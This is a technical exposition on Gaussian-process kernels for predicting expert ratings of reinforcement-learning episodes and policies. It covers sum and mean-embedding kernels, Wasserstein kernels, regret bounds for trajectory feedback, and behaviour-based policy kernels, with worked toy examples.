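Learning from the whole recording is much easier if each step contributes to the score separately. Suppose each state s has a reward r(s) that nobody knows, and the expert's opinion of an episode τ with T steps is the sum of the rewards along it:

f(τ) = r(s₁) + r(s₂) + … + r(s_T)

This is the usual return in reinforcement learning, except that we never see the individual terms. The state can include the action where actions matter. Human ratings often don't satisfy this assumption, but making it leads to a kernel that uses every step and needs no hand-chosen features.

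### A kernel built from step rewards

Put a Gaussian process on the step reward r, with prior mean zero and a kernel k that says how similar two states are. An episode's score is then a sum of jointly Gaussian variables, so the scores of all episodes are jointly Gaussian too. The covariance of two sums is the sum of the covariances of all pairs of terms, which gives

K(τ, τ′) = Σₜ Σᵤ k(sₜ, s′ᵤ)

This sum kernel compares every step of one episode with every step of the other. It is positive semidefinite because it is a covariance of random variables.

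Hayakawa and Morimura (2023), in *Policy Gradient with Kernel Quadrature*, derive a discounted version, which they use to choose which episodes to calculate rewards for when that calculation is computationally demanding. They multiply the term for steps t and u by γ^(t+u), where γ is a discount rate below 1, so later steps count for less. The same derivation works for any fixed weights on the steps. The number of evaluations of k grows with the product of the episode lengths, so comparing two 1,000-step episodes takes a million. If k is a dot product of short feature lists, adding up the features over each episode and then taking a single dot product requires less computation.

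The simplest description of a state is one-hot, a list with a 1 in that state's position and 0 everywhere else. Two steps then have covariance v if they are in the same state and 0 otherwise, so K is v times the dot product of the two episodes' visit counts.

| Episode | Visits to 0 | Visits to 1 | Visits to 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (rated 8) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| D (rated 2) | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 1 |
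| C | 1 | 1 | 1 |

We keep the prior mean of 5 for every episode, so r measures how far a step moves the score from 5. We also keep s² = 1 and set v = 3, which gives A the same prior variance of 9 as before. The kernel values are K(A, A) = 9, K(A, D) = 9 and K(D, D) = 15. The usual formulas then give predictions of 5.6 for B, with a standard deviation of 1.17, and 7.1 for C, with a standard deviation of 0.89.

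The model can also predict the reward at a single step, although the expert never rated one. The covariance between the reward of a state s and the score of an episode is Σₜ k(s, sₜ), so we can put the reward into the prediction formula as if it were the score of another episode.

| Position | Predicted reward per visit | Standard deviation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −1.5 | 0.85 |
| 1 | 0.7 | 1.45 |
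| 2 | 2.8 | 1.08 |

Each standard deviation started at 1.73. Position 1 stays the most uncertain because A and D each visit it once, so visits to it can't account for the difference between their scores of 8 and 2. B's predicted score is 1.5 points below A's 7.1 because B's pause adds a visit to position 0, and in the fitted model, time spent there lowers the score.

*Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues, 2021) proves the general fact behind this calculation as part of a method for choosing queries. If an answer is any weighted sum of state rewards plus Gaussian noise, the state rewards still form a Gaussian process after conditioning on the answer. An expert can therefore rate whole episodes, short stretches or single states, and the same model can use all the ratings.

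The one-hot case is also a form of ridge regression. In *Reinforcement Learning with Trajectory Feedback*, Efroni, Merlis and Mannor (2020) estimate the step rewards by least squares on visit counts, with a penalty λ on the squared size of the rewards. With λ = s²/v = 1/3, their formula gives exactly the three rewards in the table. The Gaussian process also gives standard deviations, and it lets nearby states share information if k is smoother than one-hot.

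### Length, averages and mean embeddings

Under the sum kernel, longer episodes have more uncertain scores. With one-hot rewards, an episode of T steps has a prior variance of vT if it visits a different state at every step, and vT² if it stays in one state throughout. With v = 3, a 1,000-step episode has a prior standard deviation between 55 and 1,732 points. This makes sense for a return, which can grow with every step, but not for a person's rating from 1 to 10.

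Dividing each sum by the number of steps makes the score an average:

K̄(τ, τ′) = K(τ, τ′) / (T T′)

The prior variance now lies between v/T and v, which causes the opposite problem. If an episode visits 1,000 different states, the model's uncertainty about its score is close to zero before any ratings are observed. Averaging also dilutes rare events such as the broken glass. If one bad step out of 1,000 lowers the score by 6 points, a reward of −6 for that step accounts for the drop under the sum kernel, but under averaging the reward would have to be −6,000.

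Cosine normalisation divides K(τ, τ′) by √(K(τ, τ) K(τ′, τ′)), which gives every episode the same prior variance. The result is still a valid kernel, because the division only multiplies each episode's score by a fixed number. The result is the same whether we start from sums or averages. On the toy episodes, the similarity is 4/√18 = 0.94 for A and B, 3/√15 = 0.77 for A and D, and exactly 1 for A and C.

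| Kernel, scaled so that A has prior variance 9 | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 5.6 (1.17) | 7.1 (0.89) |
| Average | 5.4 (0.88) | 7.1 (0.89) |
| Cosine | 5.3 (0.88) | 7.0 (0.90) |

B scores only 5.3, despite its similarity of 0.94 to an episode rated 8, because its similarity to D is 0.91 and the two ratings nearly cancel. A similarity near 1 is not very informative when every pair of episodes has one.

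The averaged kernel is better known in statistics as an inner product of kernel mean embeddings. Any valid k can be written as a dot product φ(s)·φ(s′), where φ may be an infinitely long list of features. The mean embedding of a probability distribution P over states is the average of φ(s) when s comes from P:

μ_P = E[φ(s)]

If P is an episode's state-visitation distribution, the share of its steps spent in each state, then K̄(τ, τ′) is the dot product of the two episodes' embeddings. In the one-hot case, the embedding is the list of shares, which is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) for A and (1/2, 1/4, 1/4) for B. Some kernels, such as the squared exponential, are "characteristic", meaning that different distributions always have different embeddings. With such a kernel, the embedding loses only the order of the steps and the length of the episode.

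### Scores that are not sums

A security robot might need to split its time evenly between two doors. No sum of step rewards can express this goal. If the score is an average of step rewards, an episode spent entirely in the most rewarding state scores at least as high as any other. The linear model in the mini-golf study failed for much the same reason.

The remedy is to treat the embedding as a list of features and put a nonlinear kernel on top. The straight-line distance between two embeddings is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Its square needs only quantities we already have:

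MMD²(τ, τ′) = K̄(τ, τ) + K̄(τ′, τ′) − 2K̄(τ, τ′)

With one-hot states and v = 1, MMD² is 0.04 for A and B, 0.22 for A and D, and 0 for A and C. The kernel σ² exp(−MMD²/2ℓ²) is an ordinary squared exponential on embeddings. Meunier, Pontil and Ciliberto (2022) note in *Distribution Regression with Sliced Wasserstein Kernels* that this kind of kernel is universal when k is characteristic and the states lie in a bounded region. A universal kernel can approximate any continuous function of the visitation distribution as closely as we like.

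One weakness of MMD is that it stops growing once two distributions are far enough apart. Suppose three robots stand still for a whole episode, at positions 0, 5 and 10. If k is a squared exponential with length-scale 1, MMD² between any two of them is 2.00, so it puts the robot at 0 equally far from the other two. The Wasserstein distance measures how far we'd have to move the visits of one episode to turn them into those of the other, so it puts the robot at 0 at distances 5 and 10 from the others. In one dimension it's easy to compute. We sort the positions in each episode and average the gaps between corresponding places in the two lists. This gives 0.25 for A and B and 0.67 for A and D.

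States usually have more than one dimension, so they can't be sorted. The sliced Wasserstein distance projects the states onto a line, does the one-dimensional calculation, and averages the result over many directions. Slicing also makes it possible to build a valid kernel. In the table, SW₁ uses the average gap and SW₂² uses the average squared gap.

| Kernel (for any γ > 0) | Positive semidefinite? |
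| --- | --- |
| Sum, average or cosine | Yes |
| exp(−γ MMD²) | Yes |
| exp(−γ SW₂²) | Yes |
| exp(−γ SW₁) | Yes |
| exp(−γ SW₁²) | Not in general |
| exp(−γ W₂²), with plain Wasserstein distance in several dimensions | Not in general |

MMD and SW₂ pass because each is a straight-line distance between lists of features. For SW₂, the features are the sorted projections in every direction. SW₁ isn't a distance of this kind, but its square root is, so the exponent must use SW₁ unsquared. Plain Wasserstein distance fails because the space it defines is curved, which is the same obstacle Feragen and colleagues found for distances on curved surfaces.

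*Sliced Wasserstein Kernels for Probability Distributions* (2015) introduced these kernels, but its proof covers only distributions with a smooth density, as Meunier and colleagues point out. An episode is a finite list of states and has no density, so we need their extended proof. In practice, Meunier and colleagues use a limited number of random directions, and the kernel stays valid as long as the directions are the same for every episode.

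They also compared sliced Wasserstein kernels with MMD kernels in experiments. One task was to predict how many clusters, between 1 and 10, a cloud of points came from. With 500 labelled clouds of 250 two-dimensional points, the typical error was 2.4 for SW₂ and 3.8 for MMD. The MMD model did worse than guessing 5.5 every time, which would give an error of about 2.9, so something was probably wrong with its settings, and the gap may be weak evidence about the distance itself. Sliced Wasserstein also beat MMD on images of digits and clothes, but on well-centred images of clothes, a plain squared exponential kernel on the pixels beat both.

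Universality doesn't solve the problem of the broken glass. If two 1,000-step runs differ only in one step, which is spent in an ordinary state in one run and in "glass broken" in the other, the one-hot MMD between them is only 0.0014. The length-scale ℓ has to be about 0.001 for their scores to differ much. But at that length-scale, two clean runs that spend just ten steps in different places have a correlation of practically zero, so a rating of one run is almost no help in predicting the score of another. It is better to multiply the kernel by a second kernel on a hand-chosen feature that records whether the glass broke.

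### Estimating an embedding from correlated steps

Predicting a number from a probability distribution is called distribution regression. Its theory covers two-stage sampling, where we have N labelled distributions but see only a finite sample of points from each. Szabó (2014), in *Learning Theory for Distribution Regression*, proves that ridge regression on mean embeddings still converges to the right function in this setting. Its convergence rate can match the best possible rate for exactly observed distributions. *Improved learning theory for kernel distribution regression with two-stage sampling* (2023) continues this work.

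Meunier and colleagues show that, when the true function suits the kernel, the error with N distributions and T points per distribution is at most of order N^(−1/4) + T^(−1/4) for MMD and N^(−1/4) + T^(−1/8) for sliced Wasserstein. Halving the T term therefore takes 16 times as many points for MMD and 256 times as many for sliced Wasserstein. They argue that the slower rate may not matter if the score depends on the geometry that Wasserstein distance captures. With a dozen rated episodes of 1,000 steps each, the number of ratings probably limits accuracy more than the number of steps.

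Whether T matters depends on what the expert is rating. If the rating applies to this particular run, the recorded visits are the whole input and there is nothing to estimate. If it is meant to describe the policy, the run is only a sample of the policy's behavior. The recorded visits are also only a sample if the recording omits some steps.

When the average embedding is used as an estimate, the theory's assumption of independent points is a problem, because a robot's position at one step is usually close to its position at the next. Suppose the correlation between the embeddings of two steps that are t apart is aᵗ. For a long episode, the variance of the average is then about (1 + a)/(1 − a) times what it would be with independent steps. With a = 0.9, an average over 1,000 steps is about as precise as one over 53 independent steps, and with a = 0.99 it is about as precise as one over 5.

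If the correlation between states fades fast enough, it increases the estimation error by a constant factor but doesn't change how fast the error shrinks with more data. *Finite sample properties of parametric MMD estimation* (2019) defines a correlation coefficient for embeddings and obtains error bounds of the same order as for independent data. The coefficient covers some simple processes that violate β-mixing, a standard condition that requires the past and the distant future to be nearly independent. For data that satisfy β-mixing at an exponential rate, *Reliable Risk Estimation with Kernel Mean Matching under Dependent Sampling* (2026) derives an effective sample size. *Markov Chain Convergence in Kernel-Induced Geometry* (2026) replaces mixing with a condition tied to the chosen kernel. It also covers chains that start away from their long-run distribution, which is useful because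 episodes often begin from a fixed position.

Some episodes never come to reflect the policy's overall behavior, however long they run. For example, a robot may pick one of two workbenches at random and stay there. *On the Consistency of Kernel Methods with Dependent Observations* (2024) shows that the average embedding can still converge in such cases, but to a random limit. Here the limit would be the embedding for whichever bench the robot picked. We want that limit for scoring the episode, but it would be a misleading description of the policy.

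### Telling A from its reversal

A kernel that only counts visits can't distinguish C from A unless we change the definition of a state. Adjusting k, normalising differently or collecting more ratings won't help.

One option is to add the step number to each state, so that "position 0 at step 1" and "position 0 at step 3" are different states. Another is to use transitions, such as "from 0 to 1". The table shows both options using one-hot states and cosine normalisation.

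| What counts as a state | A–B | A–C | A–D | Score of B (standard deviation) | Score of C (standard deviation) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Position | 0.94 | 1 | 0.77 | 5.3 (0.88) | 7.0 (0.90) |
| Position and step number | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 5.0 (2.86) | 2.8 (2.31) |
| Transition | 0.82 | 0 | 0.50 | 7.0 (1.89) | 2.5 (2.54) |

Adding the step number separates A from C, but it also removes nearly all the similarity between A and B. B's pause shifts every later step, so only the first step still matches. Multiplying the kernel on positions by a squared exponential kernel on step numbers instead lets neighbouring steps partly match. With a length-scale of one step, the similarity is 0.71 between A and B and 0.42 between A and C.

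Comparing transitions works better here. B contains both of A's transitions plus one from 0 to 0, so it stays close to A. C shares a transition with D and none with A, so its score drops to 2.5.

Both changes require more data, as the larger standard deviations show. With 100 positions and 1,000 steps, the model must learn about 100,000 combinations of position and step number instead of 100 positions. There are up to 10,000 transitions, though an agent that moves at most one unit at a time can make only about 300 of them. Estimation from correlated steps still works for transitions. *Change Detection of Markov Kernels with Unknown Pre and Post Change Kernel* (2022) shows that if a chain of states meets the paper's condition for estimating MMD consistently, the second-order chain built from it does too.

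Transitions capture only local order. The episodes (1, 0, 1, 2, 1) and (1, 2, 1, 0, 1) visit the two ends of the line in opposite orders but contain the same four transitions. If that difference matters to the expert, we need to compare longer runs of states or use a kernel designed to capture order, such as one based on path signatures.

### Learning from one label per episode

Theorists often use regret to describe how many ratings an agent needs to learn good behaviour when each episode gets a single number. Regret is the total difference in expected return between following the best policy for K episodes and what the agent did in those episodes. If regret grows like √K, the average shortfall per episode shrinks like 1/√K.

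Efroni and colleagues prove regret bounds of this kind for feedback that equals the sum of the step rewards. Let S be the number of states, A the number of actions and H the number of steps in an episode. When the agent also has to learn how its actions change the state, the bound for their practical algorithm is about S² A^(3/2) H^(3/2) √K. Because this bound grows with S², it is of little use for a robot with a huge number of possible states.

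*Near-Optimal Regret in Linear MDPs with Aggregate Bandit Feedback* (Cassel, Luo and colleagues, 2024) removes the number of states from the bound. It describes each state and action by d features, and assumes that the reward and the chances of moving to each next state are linear in these features. Each step number has its own d reward weights, so the method fits dH weights to the episode totals. The corresponding kernel compares step t of one episode only with step t of the other, as in the "position and step number" row of the table above.

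Their regret bound is about √(d⁵H⁷K). For five features and ten steps, ignoring constants and logarithms, this falls below the trivial bound of HK only after roughly 300 million episodes. Such bounds show that learning is possible and how its difficulty scales, but they don't predict how well a method will learn from six or sixty ratings.

Learning takes more episodes when only the total reward of each one is visible. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, study learning from a fixed set of recordings, each with one label. To get within ε of the best policy's return, the number of episodes has to grow like H⁴/ε², and they give an algorithm that achieves this up to logarithmic factors. With a reward for every step, the known lower bound is H³/ε². The extra factor of H appears even in a task with two actions and no uncertainty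 about what they do, so it comes entirely from combining H rewards into one number.

A learner can need far more recordings if the score isn't a sum. Suppose an episode earns 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. Ren and Xie prove that any learner may need about 2^H recordings for episodes of H steps, which is over a million for 20 steps. In their hard case, nearly all episodes fail, and the labels don't show which step failed. Ratings from an expert who fails a run for any mistake could be similarly uninformative early in training, when every run contains a mistake.

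In *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025) find a similar contrast when the agent gathers its own episodes. If one fixed mix of states and actions covers everything the candidate policies might do, total scores are nearly as good as step rewards. But they construct a two-step task with d reward features in which learning is easy from step rewards and requires a number of episodes exponential in d from total scores. The score in this task is the sum of the two step rewards, but each step's reward is a nonlinear function of its features.

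They also warn against fitting a reward model first and then planning with it, because the agent can get stuck collecting episodes that provide no evidence that the model is wrong. Scoring episodes with a Gaussian process has the same two stages. However, their counterexample relies on a single best-fitting reward function, while a Gaussian process also provides uncertainty estimates for its predictions.

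*On the Theory of Reinforcement Learning with Once-per-Episode Feedback* (Chatterji, Pacchiano and colleagues, 2021) studies learning when the expert labels each episode only "good" or "bad", which is less information than a numerical score. It gives an efficient algorithm whose average shortfall goes to zero if the labels follow a known type of formula with unknown parameters.

The closest match to the sum kernel is Pavlovic, Vakili and Zhao (2026), in *Learning Kernel-Based MDPs from Episodic Preferential Feedback*. They assume one unknown reward function for all steps, drawn from the functions that a kernel k can represent. In each round the agent runs two policies from the same start, and the expert says which episode was better. The probability of preferring τ to τ′ is a logistic function of f(τ) − f(τ′). Each round is therefore a difference between two sums, and the kernel between round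 (τ₁, τ₁′) and round (τ₂, τ₂′) combines four values of the sum kernel:

K(τ₁, τ₂) − K(τ₁, τ₂′) − K(τ₁′, τ₂) + K(τ₁′, τ₂′)

They fit the reward by kernel logistic regression with a penalty on its size. The agent also has to explore, but it can't work out how informative an episode will be before knowing which states it will visit. So they add a random function, drawn from a Gaussian process, to the estimated reward. This function varies most at the states that past comparisons give the least information about, so the agent sometimes tries those states.

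They prove that the average shortfall goes to zero for every Matérn kernel, a common family whose functions are rougher than those of the squared exponential. This is the first such guarantee for comparisons with kernels, and the algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of episodes. But the bound on the average shortfall can shrink extremely slowly. For a common Matérn kernel (smoothness 5/2) and five state and action dimensions, it shrinks like K^(−1/12), so halving it takes about 4,000 times as many comparisons. With ten dimensions, halving it takes about a billion times as many.

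The bound also contains a factor that grows exponentially with the largest possible gap between two scores. For episodes of ten steps with rewards between 0 and 1, this factor is about 22,000. It arises because the expert almost always prefers an episode that is far better than the other, so the answer gives very little information about the size of the gap. Pavlovic and colleagues leave open whether a better algorithm could reach the best possible rate. The only method known to reach that rate with kernels splits the state space into small regions and learns each one separately, which doesn't work when a single answer covers a whole episode.

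## Comparing episodes through the policies that produced them

Often we know which policy produced each recording, because a program trained the policies and logged their runs. If the aim is to find a good policy, we can predict its expected score

F(θ) = E[f(τ)]

where f(τ) is the score of episode τ, θ stands for the policy's parameters, and the average covers every episode that the policy might produce. The inputs to the Gaussian process are now policies, and a rating of one episode is a noisy measurement of F.

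With a kernel on policies, two episodes from the same policy get the same prediction, however differently they went. If one policy produced all four toy episodes, each gets a prediction of 5.0 with a standard deviation of 0.69, the same as the kernel on starting position gave B. That standard deviation is too small, because the noise now has to cover luck as well as the expert's inconsistency. If luck gives the ratings of one policy's episodes a variance of 9, the noise variance becomes 10 and the standard deviation rises to 1.8. To score individual episodes as well, one can add a kernel on the recordings to the kernel on policies. Each episode's score is then its policy's typical score plus its own deviation.

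Researchers have tested the policy kernels below on returns and costs that a program computes, not on human ratings.

### From a bound on scores to a kernel

A squared exponential on the parameters θ is the obvious choice, but two policies with very different parameters may act in the same way, and policies with different structures may have no parameters in common. Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli (2014), in *Using Trajectory Data to Improve Bayesian Optimization for Reinforcement Learning*, compare policies by the episodes they tend to produce. Their behaviour-based kernel starts from a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

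KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(τ) log( P(τ) / Q(τ) )

The KL divergence from P to Q is the average log ratio of an episode's probability under P to its probability under Q, when the episodes come from P. It is zero only if P and Q are the same, and infinite if P can produce an episode that Q can't. It also depends on the order of P and Q.

Let P₁ and P₂ be the distributions over episodes under two policies, and let M be the largest absolute value a score can take. Then

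|F(θ₁) − F(θ₂)| = |Σ f(τ)(P₁(τ) − P₂(τ))| ≤ M Σ |P₁(τ) − P₂(τ)|

The last sum is the variational distance V. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, says that V is at most √(2 KL(P₁‖P₂)). Since V is the same in both directions, either divergence would do. Wilson and colleagues add the two square roots to get something symmetric:

D = √KL(P₁‖P₂) + √KL(P₂‖P₁)

|F(θ₁) − F(θ₂)| ≤ √2 M D

k(θ₁, θ₂) = exp(−αD)

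The setting α corresponds to 1/ℓ. The proof doesn't require f to be a sum of step rewards, so the bound also holds when an expert marks down an entire run for one collision. Under the bound, policies that behave alike must have similar expected scores, but policies that behave differently may also have similar scores.

Suppose two policies can only move left or right, and in every state one moves right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. One step contributes 0.226 to the divergence in one direction and 0.311 in the other, so D, the sum of their square roots, is 1.03 after one step. Divergences add up over steps, so D grows with the square root of the episode's length. With α = 1, the similarity of the two policies is 0.36 after 1 step, 0.04 after 10 and 0.00003 after 100. For a 100-step task, ratings of one policy therefore carry practically no information about the other,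 although both mostly move right.

The bound doesn't justify such a fast decline. V cannot exceed 2, and √2 D passes 2 at the second step, so the bound gives no information from then on. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the bound is loose and can make the agent explore too much. One remedy is to make α proportional to 1/√T for episodes of T steps, which keeps the similarity at 0.36 for any length.

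### Estimating the distance

Calculating D exactly would require knowing how the environment responds to each action. Fortunately, only the ratio of an episode's probabilities under the two policies matters. Both probabilities contain the same factors for the starting state and for every response of the environment, so these cancel:

log( P₁(τ) / P₂(τ) ) = Σₜ log( π₁(aₜ|sₜ) / π₂(aₜ|sₜ) )

Here π(a|s) is the probability that a policy picks action a in state s. Episode A consists of two moves to the right, so it is 0.9²/0.6² = 2.25 times as likely under the first policy as under the second. For D, which goes right and then left, the ratio is 0.375. We can compute these ratios without knowing anything about the floor or the robot's motors.

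Wilson and colleagues estimate the distance by adding up log(P₁/P₂) over the recorded episodes of the first policy and log(P₂/P₁) over those of the second. The printed formula omits the square roots in D. It also sums over episodes, whereas the definition averages over them, so recording ten episodes of each policy instead of one makes the estimated distance about ten times as large. If the experiments used the formula as printed, similarity fell off much faster than one would expect from the theorem.

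Small samples cause another problem. In a one-step task with one recorded episode per policy, one policy might go right with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.6. There is then a 6 per cent chance that the first goes left and the second goes right. In that case the estimated distance is −log 6, which makes the similarity 6. If each policy's score has a prior variance of 1, the variance of the difference between the two scores comes out as 1 + 1 − 12 = −10, but a variance can't be negative. Putting the square roots back doesn't help, because a negative number has no real square root.

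Bayesian optimisation also has to evaluate the kernel for policies that nobody has run yet. For these, Wilson and colleagues reuse the episodes of a policy that has been run and reweight them, a technique called importance sampling. If q is the ratio of an episode's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, each episode contributes

q log q − log q = (q − 1) log q

to the distance. This is never negative, but it can vary enormously. When the new policy goes right with probability 0.9 and the old one with 0.6, the variance of q is 23 after 10 steps and about 7 × 10¹³ after 100. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that the variance can be large, but report that the errors didn't harm their results.

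### Is it a valid kernel?

Wilson and colleagues present exp(−αD) as a valid kernel but don't prove that it is positive semidefinite. By Schoenberg's theorem, it is valid for every α only if D is conditionally negative definite, and D is not.

The similarity between policies is not always a valid covariance. For example, three policies in a one-step task might go right with probability one in a hundred, one in a million and one in ten billion. With α = 1, the similarity is 0.679 between the first two, 0.996 between the last two, and 0.596 between the first and last. If these similarities are used as covariances, the sum of the three scores weighted by 3, −22 and 20 has a variance of −1.75, which is impossible because a variance cannot be negative. A policy has to be very close to deterministic to produce probabilities like these, so the fault may seldom appear in practice.

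Without the square roots, even ordinary policies can produce a negative variance. For policies that go right with probability 0.001, 0.01 and 0.1, the weights 2, −3 and 1 give a variance of −0.08 at α = 1. With the square roots restored, the same three policies give no negative variance for any α.

The variational distance V avoids the difficulty because it is a sum of absolute differences, which is conditionally negative definite, so exp(−αV) is always a valid kernel. V also gives a tighter bound than D. It doesn't require a model of the environment, although Wilson and colleagues set it aside for that reason. V is twice the average of max(0, 1 − P₂(τ)/P₁(τ)) over episodes from the first policy, and the environment also cancels from this ratio. The table compares the three formulas on the policies with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, with α = 1. For the printed formula, it uses the average value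 of the estimate from one episode per policy.

| Kernel | 1 step | 10 steps | 100 steps | Always valid? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| exp(−αD), as defined | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.00003 | No |
| Printed formula, without square roots | 0.58 | 0.005 | 5 × 10⁻²⁴ | No |
| exp(−αV) | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.14 | Yes |

Over long episodes, V is close to 2 for nearly every pair of policies, so the kernel assigns them all about the same similarity. If we estimate each pair's distance from different episodes, sampling error can still make the kernel matrix invalid.

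### Five benchmarks

Wilson and colleagues tested the kernel on five simulated control tasks, with the policy's return as the score. They left α at 1 throughout but tuned the width of the competing squared exponential kernel for each task, which if anything favoured the squared exponential. The results for the first four tasks are averages over 40 runs.

| Task | Policy parameters | Result with the behaviour-based kernel |
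| --- | --- | --- |
| Drive an underpowered car up a hill | 16 | Much less redundant search than with the squared exponential |
| Swing up a two-link acrobat | 12 | A smaller advantage over the squared exponential |
| Balance a pole on a cart | 4 | Beat every other method that doesn't learn a model of the task |
| Reach a target with a three-joint arm | 12 | Settled on an optimal policy almost immediately |
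| Balance a bicycle | 100 | No progress in 300 episodes |

The behaviour-based kernel helped on the car task because it treated policies that produced similar actions from the starting position as repeats. With the squared exponential, the search kept choosing such policies because their parameters were far apart. On the arm, the behaviour-based kernel quickly ruled out much of the policy space as redundant, whereas the other model-free methods needed about 1,000 episodes to reach the same result. It helped less with the acrobat because small changes in the parameters produced very different action sequences, leaving more behaviours to search.

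In the bicycle task, different actions can produce nearly the same motion. A rider who steers right, left, right, left moves much like one who steers left, right, left, right. But if two policies prefer opposite directions with probability 0.9 at every step, the kernel value exp(−D) is about 3 × 10⁻¹² after 100 steps. A kernel on visited states could assign the two rides a high similarity. The squared exponential kernel also failed on this task. The method that learned to balance used a linear kernel on the policy parameters and set the Gaussian process's prior mean with a rough simulator learned from the recorded episodes.

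The learned simulator also works for deterministic policies, which the behaviour-based kernel can't compare because the divergences between them are usually infinite. *A survey on policy search algorithms for learning robot controllers* (2018) reports that the combined approach learned several tasks in fewer than ten episodes, but that learning a simulator gets harder with more state and action dimensions, and Bayesian optimisation gets harder with more policy parameters.

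### The Fisher kernel on single episodes

A policy can also supply a kernel on its individual episodes. Ghavamzadeh, Engel and Valko (2026), in *Bayesian Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic Algorithms*, which extends conference papers from 2006 and 2007, describe each episode by how a small change in the policy's parameters would change its probability:

u(τ) = ∇ log P(τ|θ) = Σₜ ∇ log π(aₜ|sₜ, θ)

The environment drops out again, because it doesn't depend on θ. The Fisher kernel is a dot product of these gradients, rescaled by the Fisher information matrix G:

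k(τ, τ′) = u(τ)ᵀ G⁻¹ u(τ′), where G = E[u(τ) u(τ)ᵀ]

The kernel is positive semidefinite because it is a dot product of feature vectors. The rescaling makes the kernel independent of how we parametrise the policy.

Suppose a policy has one parameter, the log odds of going right, and currently goes left or right with equal probability. Each move right adds ½ to u and each move left subtracts ½, so u is 1 for A, −1 for C and 0 for D. G is ½ for two-step episodes. The kernel is therefore 2 between A and itself, −2 between A and C, and 0 between D and any episode, including itself.

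If we scale the kernel so that A has a prior variance of 9, C's predicted score is 2.3, only because its moves are the opposite of A's. D's predicted score is exactly 5, with no uncertainty, even though the expert gave it a 2. For an episode of D's length, the model learns only how the score changes with the number of moves to the right and treats everything else as noise.

Such a kernel makes little sense for scoring episodes, but it suits estimating the gradient of a policy's expected return, which Ghavamzadeh and colleagues do with a Gaussian process to improve the policy. That gradient equals E[f(τ) u(τ)], so any part of the return that is uncorrelated with u contributes nothing to it. With this kernel, the integrals needed for the estimate also have exact solutions.

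One variant uses the kernel (1 + uᵀG⁻¹u′)² and applies it to each component of the product of the return and u, rather than to the return itself. Both variants gave more accurate gradients than plain averaging over the same number of episodes, and the improvement was clearest with the squared kernel. The method works even when the agent can't observe the full state, because it treats each episode as a single unit.

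Wilson and colleagues point out that the Fisher kernel can't compare policies. Both u and G refer to a single θ, so G has to be recalculated after every policy update, and the method collects new episodes each time. This would be very wasteful for a large set of ratings gathered during training.

### Comparing actions in the same states

Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Active Offline Policy Selection*, tackle a common practical problem. An engineer has trained many policies on recorded data and can afford only a limited number of test runs to find the best one. The authors show every policy the same set of recorded states and compare the actions it would take:

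d̄(π₁, π₂) = average over states s of d(π₁(s), π₂(s))

k(π₁, π₂) = σ² exp(−d̄/ℓ)

For continuous actions, such as joint velocities, d is the straight-line distance between the two actions. For discrete actions, d is 0 if they are the same and 1 if they differ.

This kernel works for deterministic policies and can compare an untried policy without new episodes. Because d̄ is an average, the kernel also doesn't shrink as episodes get longer. It is valid for every length-scale because the exponential of an average is a product of valid kernels, one per state, and all pairs of policies use the same states.

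Konyushkova and colleagues compared policies by their actions in 1,000 randomly chosen states. In preliminary tests on three tasks, some more selective choices, such as initial states or states with low rewards, also looked promising, but the researchers kept random sampling because it was simplest. Joining each policy's actions into one long list and measuring the distance between lists worked worse, because distances became uninformative in so many dimensions. Smoother kernels also did slightly worse.

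The Gaussian process also used estimates from off-policy evaluation, which estimates a policy's return from recorded data without running the policy, and treated each estimate as another noisy observation. The main experiments covered nine simulated control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games. Each control task had 50 candidate policies, and each of the other tasks and games had 200.

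Experiments compared the kernel with a model that treats every policy as independent. They covered all three groups of tasks, with and without the off-policy estimates, and with test runs chosen either actively or uniformly. The kernel gave better results in 11 of these 12 settings and made no difference in the other. It helped most when there were many candidate policies. On the robot-arm tasks, increasing their number from 25 to 200 barely affected the full method but greatly worsened the results of the independent model with uniformly chosen test runs. This is because the extra policies were mostly variations on behaviours already in the set.

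Part of the gain may arise because the distances reflect how each policy was trained. On one task, a running humanoid, the distance matrix has three blocks, one for each training algorithm. As with the surgeons who could be identified from their recordings, this helps only while new candidates come from the same sources as the old ones.

The real-robot task was to stack objects of various shapes. In each experiment, the method chose among 20 policies drawn from a set of 36. The off-policy estimates already ranked these very well, but the full method found better policies after fewer than 200 evaluations. Results varied a lot between repetitions. The authors then used the evaluations of all 36 policies to predict the returns of 69 snapshots saved while training the best one. They ran the five most promising snapshots on the robot, and all five beat the existing best policy by 1.6 to 5 per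 cent. They ran no randomly chosen snapshots for comparison, so we can't tell how much of the improvement was due to the kernel.

Averaging over states dilutes rare but decisive differences, just as averaging over steps does. The average may also include states that neither policy would ever reach. As future work, Konyushkova and colleagues suggest looking for the most informative states. The bicycle problem also remains, since opposite steering still counts as a large difference.

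### Successors from 2025 and 2026

In *Enhancing Offline Model-Based RL via Active Model Selection*, Yang, Hung and colleagues (2025) apply the idea one step earlier, to choosing among simulators learned from recorded data. Each simulator's score is the real return of the policy trained in it. They compare the simulators by the next state and reward that each predicts from the same recorded states, because training all the policies and comparing those would take a great deal of computation.

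The experiments covered nine combinations of a simulated walking robot and a dataset, with 150 candidate simulators each. On the scoring scale, 0 means finding the best candidate and 100 means a return of zero. The method's average score was 27.7 after 5 evaluations and 15.7 after 20. Choosing by prediction error on held-out data scored 46.5, and choosing by off-policy evaluation scored 42.2. Comparing the weights of the simulators' neural networks generally did worse than comparing the simulators' predictions. Predicting 5 or 20 steps ahead also slowed the search, probably because errors build up.

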